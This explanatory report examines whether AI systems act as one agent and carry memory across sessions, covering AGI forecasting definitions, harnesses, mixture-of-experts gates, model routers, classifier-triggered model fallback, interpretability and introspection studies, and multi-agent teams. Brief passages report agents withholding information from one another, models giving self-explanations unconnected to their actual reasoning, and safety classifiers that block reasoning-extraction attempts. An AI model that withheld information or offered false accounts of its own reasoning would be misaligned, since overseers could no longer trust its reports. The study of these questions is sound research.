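# Architectural unity and memory continuity in AI systems

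## The two requirements and the parts of an AI system

Architectural unity is the degree to which an AI system's parts share state and control at one time, so that the whole acts and reports as one agent. Memory continuity is the degree to which the system carries what it learned or did in one session into later sessions, so that its later behaviour changes. Both properties come up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They also matter to anyone who gives an AI system a job that lasts for months. A typical assistant today consists of one or more trained networks with ordinary software around them, and the networks usually start every job in exactly the same state. Whether such an arrangement amounts to a single agent that persists from task to task depends on what one means by "single" and "persists".

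### A definition that asks for one system

Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast future events, hosts one of the more explicit attempts to write unity into a definition of AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defines AGI as a "single unified software system" that can meet four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. The system must be able to:

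- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chat programs;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions turn on working out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
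- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020; "weakly" was added to the title later. A harder companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened that August. It has the same unity requirement, and its criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Both questions were still open in 2026. In one listing from that year, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and November 2030 for the harder one, from about 1,900.

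A "unified" system is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. The harder question, which the independent researcher Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes on AI timelines, defines the word in the same way, but its examples are a question-and-answer task and the assembly of a scale model. In both versions, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", each specialised to one kind of test, in favour of a single system applicable to many problems. It is not meant as an extra test of introspection.

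The gloss combines a behavioural sign (the system can talk about what it is doing) with a claim about construction (it is one thing inside), but one can hold without the other. Suppose a developer connects a language model to a separate network that only plays Atari games. The game network writes a log of its moves, and the language model turns the log into a running commentary. A listener would hear the system report its progress and name the objects on the screen. But the two components share only a log file, which is fairly clearly the kind of cobbled-together arrangement the gloss is meant to exclude.

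A developer could also do the opposite by fine-tuning one large language model, which means training it further on chosen examples, for SAT mathematics, Winograd questions and the game. The same network would then do all of these, with no separable part for any of them. It would be one system but might still be useless at anything else. The limits on SAT papers and hours of play make such training harder. The phrase about many problems suggests that the author wanted a system that could do more than pass the four tests, but the criteria don't test for anything else.

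### What the wording leaves open

The two requirements do not settle how to treat tools. When a model solves an SAT problem by writing and running a short program, it has help from outside the network, and it is unclear whether the program is part of the single system or a specialised sub-system. Evaluators of current models face the same difficulty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In one set of runs the model could execute its own code, and for each game it built board parsers, search algorithms, planners and persistent notes. The human participants in the same benchmark had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That is a sensible way to report a score, but it doesn't much help a judge who must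 decide whether a single system has passed.

Systems with several networks raise a similar problem. The Atari player with its separate commentator looks like a clear failure. A component that converts images of exam pages into a form a language model can process is also specialised, but to a kind of input rather than a task, so it is harder to say that it makes the whole system cobbled together. The wording is no clearer about a router, a component that chooses which of several models answers a request.

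The definition sets even fewer requirements for memory. The game test does require some retention, since a system that lost everything after each attempt could hardly learn to get through 24 rooms. The criteria do not specify where the system must store what it learns, so a file of notes would seem to satisfy them as well as a change in the network itself. They also do not require that knowledge to last after the test, so a system could forget the game by the next day and still satisfy the definition. At least one later AGI score, however, includes long-term memory among the abilities it measures.

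People who bet on these questions have read them differently. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader staked 500 units on "no", citing the game and the "unified system" requirement. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* reflects the opposite worry, that a rigid model that cannot create new capabilities for itself might still count. These are the views of two individuals, but they show how much a forecast can depend on how the question is read. On Metaculus, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide contested cases by majority vote, which would settle the forecast but do little to clarify the concept.

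### One system now, the same system later

Much of the trouble comes from confusing the question of what makes a collection of parts one system at a given time with the question of what makes a system the same one that existed earlier. Philosophers call the first question synchronic and the second diachronic, and they ask both about people and institutions as well as machines. The Metaculus gloss is an answer to the synchronic question and is meant to describe architectural unity. Memory continuity is one possible answer to the diachronic question. Someone might instead hold that a system stays the same as long as it runs the same network or does the same job, whatever memories it retains.

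For example, a firm that keeps its books in pounds might use an AI assistant to close its accounts each month. The assistant collects the invoices, matches them to bank payments, posts entries to the ledger and writes a short statement for the owner. In January the bookkeeper tells the assistant that one supplier bills in euros. The supplier's invoices don't show the currency, so an assistant that lacks this fact will enter 4,000 euros as 4,000 pounds and overstate the firm's costs.

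Suppose that the assistant is a single network that retains nothing between jobs. It processes the invoices, does the matching and writes the statement. In January it can explain any entry because it did all the work. In February it remembers none of this and enters the supplier's bill in pounds. Matuschak had this combination in mind when he called GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He was making a claim about general ability, and he thought the amnesia qualified that claim but did not refute it.

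A team of models that share a lasting record could replace the single network. One model handles invoices, another handles bank payments and a third writes the statement, and all of them use the same supplier file. Continuity is good, because the bookkeeper's remark goes into the file in January and is still there in February for whichever model handles the supplier. Unity is weaker, because the model that writes the statement cannot explain why the invoice model chose a particular entry unless the reason is also on file. Documentation from Unify, a software vendor, describes a similar design. A central model passes questions about, say, contacts to a "manager" that runs its own language model, with its own instructions, tools and conversation. The central model does not need information about how the contacts are stored, and each manager can use a different model. A fast model can therefore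 do simple lookups while a powerful one does the reasoning, but no single part has all the information about the job.

An assistant can have both properties, as when one network does all the work, can account for it, and still has the euro fact in February. This is roughly what the firm would expect of a human bookkeeper. An assistant can also have neither, as when the firm uses three unconnected services that each start every run with no memory of earlier ones. The fact can then be lost even within January, because the bookkeeper tells the invoice service and the service that writes the statement never receives it.

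All four arrangements are easy to build, so evidence that a system has one property is not evidence that it has the other. But the boundaries between the arrangements are not sharp, because a shared file also connects the members of a team at any given time. The more of their reasoning they write into it, the closer they come to reporting as one.

### The parts, and one request through them

Such an assistant is built around a model, which is a trained neural network. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine what the network computes. The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary software that controls what input the model receives and runs its tools. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster is usually a standard commercial model plus a program that leads it through a long research process. The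 program supplies prompts, tools and advice on when to create subagents, which are additional running copies that handle part of the task. Within two minutes of receiving one question, the forecaster on trial had started three subagents and read 16 websites.

In January the bookkeeper types a request to close the month's accounts and adds the remark about the supplier. This opens a session, one bounded conversation or job. The harness combines the message with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and software splits the text into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The tokens go into the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at once. The window has a maximum length, measured in tokens.

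The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

*p*(next token | tokens in the context window; weights)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the window, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Apart from chance in picking tokens, the reply depends only on the tokens in the window and the weights, so the euro fact can affect it only if it is among those tokens or training has put it into the weights. In January it is among the tokens, because the bookkeeper has just typed it.

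The model cannot open the ledger by itself. It needs a tool, which is a program it can call through the harness. To request January's invoices, the model produces text in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, queries the accounting software and places the result, including the supplier's invoice for 4,000, in the window. Because the window also contains the bookkeeper's remark, the model can then call another tool for the exchange rate, convert the sum and return an entry for the harness to post.

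All this happens in one instance, a single running use of the model on one stream of input. Many instances can run at once from the same weights. If the firm's owner opens a separate conversation that afternoon and asks about the supplier, the instance that replies has the same weights but a different context window, which doesn't contain the euro fact. Saying that the bookkeeper has told "the model" is therefore imprecise, because she has told only one instance.

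A long job takes many requests to the model, and the harness controls what carries over from each request to the next. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games through two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, in long conversations, uses compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, and the best Provider Adapter score at any setting was 99.9%. Because the model was the same, each score reflects the model together with its harness. The harnesses differ in more than one way, however, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from preserved reasoning and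 how much from compaction. It also covers only state carried through a single game, which is much easier to arrange than state carried from one month to the next.

When the accounts balance, the bookkeeper ends the session and the instance stops. This discards its working state, which consists of the contents of the context window and the intermediate results computed from them. The weights remain unchanged, since answering a request does not alter them. Any notes or logs that the harness saved also remain, as do the ledger entries in the firm's accounting software. A saved transcript affects later work only if software puts it, or something drawn from it, back into a context window or uses it for training.

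The ledger holds an indirect trace of the bookkeeper's remark, an invoice for 4,000 beside an entry for a smaller sum in pounds. A February instance that retrieved both might infer the currency from the mismatch. One that retrieved only the new invoice would have no basis for inferring it, and the bookkeeper would have to repeat the remark unless the harness had saved it and supplied it again.

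## One network or several: experts, routers and model switching

The January example used only one model. Many commercial assistants have several parts, which can share anything from a whole internal state to nothing but text. A mixture of experts is at the integrated end because it is one network that runs only some of its blocks for each token. At the other end, software chooses between separate models for each message. Engineers call the selecting component a "router" in both designs, so the two are easy to confuse. This report calls the component inside a network a "gate" and keeps the earlier meaning of "router".

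### A mixture of experts

A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers adjusts that vector step by step. In an ordinary network every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture of experts replaces part of some layers with several parallel blocks, the experts, and adds a small gate that chooses among them. If *x* is the vector that reaches such a layer, the output is

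*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* experts with the highest gate scores

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the vector that expert *i* computes from *x*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight that the gate gives to it. The other experts do no computation for that token. A developer can therefore make the network much larger without making each token much more expensive to process.

Take a layer with four experts and *k* = 2. For the token "euros", the gate gives experts 1 to 4 the scores 0.6, −0.3, 2.0 and 0.1, so experts 3 and 1 run. A common way to turn scores into weights is to raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total:

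*g*₃ = *e*^2.0 / (*e*^2.0 + *e*^0.6) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82) ≈ 0.8, and *g*₁ ≈ 0.2

If expert 3 returns (1.0, −2.0) and expert 1 returns (3.0, 0.5), the layer's output is

0.8 × (1.0, −2.0) + 0.2 × (3.0, 0.5) = (1.4, −1.5)

Real vectors have thousands of numbers instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. The network adds this blend to the token's vector and passes the result on. Later layers receive no separate record of which experts contributed to it.

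The gate chooses experts again for every token in every expert layer, so one word of the bookkeeper's remark can pass through dozens of experts and the next word through a different set. The name "expert" misleadingly suggests a specialist who handles questions in one field. No expert could answer a question by itself, because each one takes a vector from the middle of a computation and returns another that only the later layers can use. Developers normally don't assign subjects to the experts. Training adjusts the experts, the gate and the rest of the network together to reduce the same prediction errors, and any division of labour results from this. Between the expert layers, attention lets the computation at one token draw on the vectors at earlier tokens, whichever experts shaped them.

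A mixture of experts is one network because its experts read from and write to the same internal state and depend on one another to do anything useful. The active weights share that state even though most of the model's weights are idle for any one token, which a strict reader of Metaculus' "unified system" requirement might object to.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI has used the word "unified" for a much looser design. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it presented the product as one unified system that responds quickly or thinks for longer as needed. The system card, a technical document on the release, describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answers most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. Each has a "mini" version that handles the remaining queries once a user reaches a usage limit. Pro subscribers also got GPT-5 pro, a version with extended reasoning.

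OpenAI's router selects a model in real time based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it continuously on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. This training can teach the router to pick the better model for a request, but it doesn't give the models a shared internal state.

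Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called GPT-5 in ChatGPT "a weird hybrid that switches between different models". OpenAI said in the system card that it would integrate the capabilities into a single model in the near future, which suggests that they were still in separate models. The router unified the user's experience by putting those models behind one name and one text box.

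If the bookkeeper's first message goes to the fast model and she then types "think hard about why the totals don't match", the router can send the second message to the reasoning model. The harness supplies the text of the conversation, including the remark about euros, and the reasoning model processes it from the beginning. It can't use the vectors that the fast model computed, because they work only with the weights that produced them. It also can't use the fast model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute earlier tokens.

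The euro fact survives this switch because it is in the text, but the reason for an earlier decision survives only if the fast model wrote it down, as in the team of models that share a file. A system with a router can therefore act as one agent towards the user even though each model has only the conversation as a record of the others' work.

OpenAI soon changed how much the router decided. Within days of the launch, it brought back manual modes that let users choose between a quick answer and longer reasoning. In September 2025, it added safety routing, which could send a message on a sensitive topic to a different model from the one the user had selected. The switch applied only to that message. In December, it removed the router for users on the Free and Go plans, who then got the fast model unless they asked for more reasoning.

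Manual modes give the user some of the control, so the system does less to coordinate its parts. With per-message routing, the system takes back some of that control, and two consecutive replies under one name can come from different models. A question about the first reply may then go to a model that did not write it.

### Fallback in the Claude apps of late 2026

Anthropic's Claude apps start from a manual choice. The user picks a model from a menu, and the software overrides the choice only when a safety check flags something. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page that also covers Opus 5.5, explains this as "fallback". Automated classifiers check every request, and if one of them blocks it, the software can run the request again on a less capable model in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation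 with Fable 5* describes a similar scheme for another family of models. The replacement depends on the topic:

| Topic of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | An Opus model |

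After a fallback, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model answered. The menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

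The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. An attachment from a laboratory supplier with details about a toxin could in principle switch the bookkeeper's session to another model, even though she typed nothing unusual. The replacement model can't reuse the internal state that the first model built up while processing the conversation, so Anthropic gives a billing credit for the "cache miss".

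Developers who call the models directly get no automatic switch by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request to Fable 5 returns a normal response marked "refusal", and the developer can then send the same request to another Claude model. If the developer names a fallback model in advance, the interface resends the request automatically and marks the answer to show this.

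A benchmark score for "Claude Opus 5.5 with fallback" is therefore best read as the combined score of several models. Opus 5.5 answers whatever the classifiers let through, and Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 may answer the rest. Without fallback, a refusal can count as the model's answer, as it does by default in the evaluation software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, unless the agent under test retries. When a fallback model answers, the software cannot recover the category of the original refusal, because Anthropic's interface doesn't report it. The effect of fallback on the score depends on the test. If two questions in a thousand fall back, the score is almost entirely that of Opus 5.5, but on a test of offensive cybersecurity, much of the score could come from Opus 4.8's answers.

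Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has another feature with almost the same name, fallbackModel. Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*, a post on the company's technical blog, explains that it switches models when the main model is overloaded or unavailable. During compaction, the tool will not switch to a model with a smaller context window, because the conversation might not fit.

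### Whether one network is integrated inside

A single network at least keeps its internal state in one place, but some parts of the network may be unable to use that state, and the model's reports about its work may not come from the information that guided the work. Researchers at Anthropic investigated both possibilities in the company's own models.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which many of those processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations in Claude models with the same functions as this workspace. They took no position on whether the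 models have subjective experience.

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an internal vector disposes the model to produce, now or later. A small change to the vector *h* at layer ℓ and token position *t* shifts the final layer's vectors at that position and at later ones. A matrix called a Jacobian describes these shifts to a first approximation. The researchers averaged it over many positions and a thousand prompts:

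*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an internal vector by this matrix, then applying the network's usual output step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so high scores go to words the model is generally disposed to output in a suitable context. Each token has its own direction in the internal state. The J-space consists of the vectors that combine a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

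Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space does by swapping one concept for another and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

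One representation can also serve several operations. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" made the model give the Chinese answers for capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked 76 times, and 101 times at double strength, which is still only about half. Swaps between countries were the most reliable. Swaps between number words did poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens represents them badly.

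The J-space is a small part of the model's internal state but has a disproportionate influence on its output. In one test, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the component inside the J-space, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder outside it. Swapping the J-space component brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same overall magnitude.

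But much of the network's work bypasses this channel. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the channel during a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in its language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The network also tracks the length of a line of text to break lines in the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the count. Swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 for one passage, while the same kind of swap had no effect on where it broke the line.

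Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that written steps take over work that the J-space would otherwise do.

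These networks are integrated to a degree. Many operations read from a common channel, the J-space, but it is narrow and much competent behaviour does not need it. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any one point. Each network is still much more closely integrated than two models that share a transcript, because the channel carries intermediate results that never become text.

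The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It returns them as an unordered collection, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. It finds little in the first third of the layers, which may reflect the network itself or a weakness of the method. The researchers cannot yet say how content enters the J-space or predict which tasks will need it. They worked mainly with large Claude models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

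Anthropic invited outside specialists to comment, and they were impressed but had reservations. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, found many parallels with the human workspace. But they stressed that the network largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity and keeps no lasting memory of a conversation. They also wondered whether a suitably partitioned model could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. In the same commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors remained uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace.

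### What a model can report about its own reasoning

An explanation can sound right without drawing on the process it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for genuine introspection:

- the description of the internal state must be accurate;
- it must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description;
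- the influence must be internal, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output;
- the model must first register the state as a state of its own, and not merely feel a pull towards the relevant word.

Lindsey did not demonstrate the last condition directly, though he designed some of the tests to give indirect evidence for it.

*Signs of introspection in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises the experiments. To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity for a word and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.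 At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

Lindsey tested whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes". The injections did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". The result is still modest, since the model failed about four times out of five in an artificial situation that the prompt had described in advance. The details it added about how the "thought" felt may be invented.

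Later work separates detecting an injected concept from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the injection test in large open-source models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify its content. This distinction matters a lot for explaining reasoning, because knowing that something is unusual is far less useful than knowing what it is. Gurnee and colleagues linked naming the content to the J-space. When they disabled the 1% of attention components in the workspace layers that best relay J-space content between tokens, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling randomly chosen components had no such effect.

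In another experiment, closer to an everyday request for an explanation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, which shows that a model's account of its own output can depend on its earlier internal state and not only on rereading the output. It also shows that tampering with that state can make the account false.

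A model may not report relevant information even when it is in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model still argued for the forced choice in 88% of cases.

A model's explanation of its arithmetic can be partly right. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, at successively later layers. A model that listed those steps would be describing something that happened inside it, but it might not describe correctly how it added 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache point out that earlier work by the same Anthropic group found that what a language model reports about an addition has little to do with how it reached the result. Metaculus' example of a system that can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem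 doesn't distinguish between listing the steps and explaining how each one was carried out.

A switch between models removes even this limited access. If Opus 5.5 posts an entry and the session then falls back to Opus 5, the entry is text that the second model did not produce, much like the word that Lindsey inserted. The second model might reject an entry that looks odd, or accept a plausible one and give a reason that played no part in the original decision. The label on each response shows the bookkeeper which model made the entry, but not why it did so.

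## One agent or a team: harnesses, tools and subagents

When software switches models mid-conversation, the models work one after another, and each reads what the last one wrote. Many harnesses instead divide a job among several instances that run at the same time. Each instance has its own context window, so it can't see the others' work unless the harness passes it on. Whether such a team acts as one agent, and whether it outperforms a single instance, depends largely on what information passes between the instances.

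### The loop that makes a model an agent

A model by itself turns one input into one output. An agent is a model in a loop, and the harness runs the loop:

1. The harness assembles the context from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the task and the record of steps so far.
2. It calls the model, which returns either a request for a tool or a final answer.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it.
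4. The harness appends the request and the result to the record and returns to step 1.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as three equations. If *h*ₜ is the record at step *t*, then

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ)

*o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The model's policy π chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the record, and the environment *E* returns a result *o*ₜ. The symbol ⊕ means that the harness appends both to the record. In the January example, *h*₀ contains the bookkeeper's request and her remark about euros, and the remark stays in the record as each tool call adds to it.

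*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) gives names to the parts of such a system. Its framework, CoALA, draws on older designs for programs that combine memory, learning and decision-making. It divides an agent's memory into four stores:

- working memory, which contains whatever the current decision needs, such as recent inputs and goals;
- episodic memory, which records past experience, such as a log of how the December accounts went;
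- semantic memory, which contains facts, such as a file on each supplier;
- procedural memory, which contains the knowledge of how to do things, partly in the model's weights and partly in the harness's code.

CoALA uses the term "grounding" for actions on the outside world, such as posting an entry. It also defines three internal actions. Retrieval copies something from a long-term store into working memory, reasoning reads working memory and adds new conclusions to it, and learning writes to a long-term store. In each cycle the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose and evaluate possible actions, then executes the best one and observes the result. An agent can also learn by rewriting its own code, but CoALA treats this as much riskier than adding a fact or an episode, because the change can introduce bugs or defeat the designers' intentions.

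Working memory is a data structure that the harness keeps between calls to the model, and each call receives only a selection from it. This is partly why GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same games differed so much between two harnesses. Even a single agent is therefore a series of separate calls. They count as one agent because they all read from and add to the same record, while a team has several records.

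### What a lead instance passes on

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common way to organise a team. A lead instance receives the user's question, works out a strategy and saves its plan outside the context window, because the harness truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at once. Each runs its own loop of searches and sends its findings back. The lead combines the findings and either creates more subagents or ends the research. Finally, a separate instance matches the claims in the report to their sources.

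A subagent doesn't see the lead agent's conversation with the user, so it relies on the lead's description of the task. Anthropic found that this description needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. In early versions, the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead could also create 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers added rules to the prompt: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

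Information is lost when the lead agent delegates a task and again when the subagent reports back. The lead reduces the conversation and its own reasoning to a few paragraphs, and the subagent reduces dozens of pages to a short list of findings, usually leaving out dead ends and doubtful cases. Much of this is intentional, since it keeps the lead's context window free for the overall question. But the lead can't easily tell what a subagent left out. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the lead also couldn't correct a subagent partway through, because it waited for the whole group to finish, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another.

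### Two subagents and one invoice

Suppose the lead divides the January accounts between two subagents, one to post invoices to the ledger and the other to match bank payments to them. If the lead doesn't pass on the bookkeeper's remark about the currency, the invoice subagent will enter 4,000 euros as 4,000 pounds. The harness can prevent this by sending the whole conversation to both subagents.

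But suppose both subagents have the remark. The invoice subagent converts the sum at the rate on the invoice date, say 0.86 pounds to the euro, and posts £3,440. By the day of payment the rate has moved to 0.87, so the bank takes £3,480. The payment subagent assumes the ledger will show the invoice at the sum the bank took, so it marks the invoice as paid and posts no exchange difference.

The firm could correctly record either a cost of £3,440 and an exchange loss of £40, or a cost of £3,480 from the start. Together, the two subagents record only a cost of £3,440 against a payment of £3,480, so the ledger shows a £40 overpayment that never happened. Neither subagent misread its instructions, and neither had reason to report its choice, because nothing in its window indicated that there was another option. A single agent would probably have avoided the error, since its first entry would have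 been in its window when it reached the payment.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, imagines two subagents building a clone of *Flappy Bird*, one making the background and the other the bird. Without enough context, the first may build scenery from a different game. Even when both have the original task, they may choose different visual styles, because neither can see the other's work. Yan draws two principles from this example: agents should share the full record of their work, not just messages about it, and developers should remember that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict. He advises developers to rule out by default any design that violates either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is one agent working sequentially, with an extra model to compress the history if it grows too long.

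Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, replied that the extra model makes Cognition's own design multi-agent. The disagreement is partly about words, but it shows that counting models isn't enough to tell one agent from a team. A model that only summarises makes few decisions that could conflict with the main agent's, although it does decide what to leave out.

Anthropic published its account of the research system the day after Yan's essay. The two mostly concern different kinds of work, so they disagree less than they may seem to. Two subagents that write parts of the same program can damage each other's results, but two that read different websites can't. Anthropic also conceded that teams suit most coding tasks less well than research, and are a poor fit wherever all the agents need the same context.

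### What the comparisons found

Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 4 agent with a team in which Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. The team did 90.2% better on the company's internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

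The two sides used different amounts of computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic attributes the success of teams mainly to their using enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% is a fair measure of what the product gained, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Separate windows may still be the practical way to use that many tokens, because a single window fills up.

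Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups of failure: faults in the design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents; and inadequate checking of results. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists withholding information and ignoring another agent's input among the misalignment types. What appears to be an earlier version of the study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in that version, clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve the problem.

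Cemri and colleagues also argued that better models would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. This is plausible, and the invoice example illustrates it. But a catalogue of team failures can't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks, and unclear instructions or poor checking can make a single agent fail too.

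Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic of these comparisons. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving each design the same tools and prompts. In an independent team, the subagents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has a lead that directs the subagents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, the subagents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead, but its subagents can also message each other. A revision in 2026 brought the total to 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The last two columns below show the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

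| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
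| Terminal-Bench | Technical work through typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

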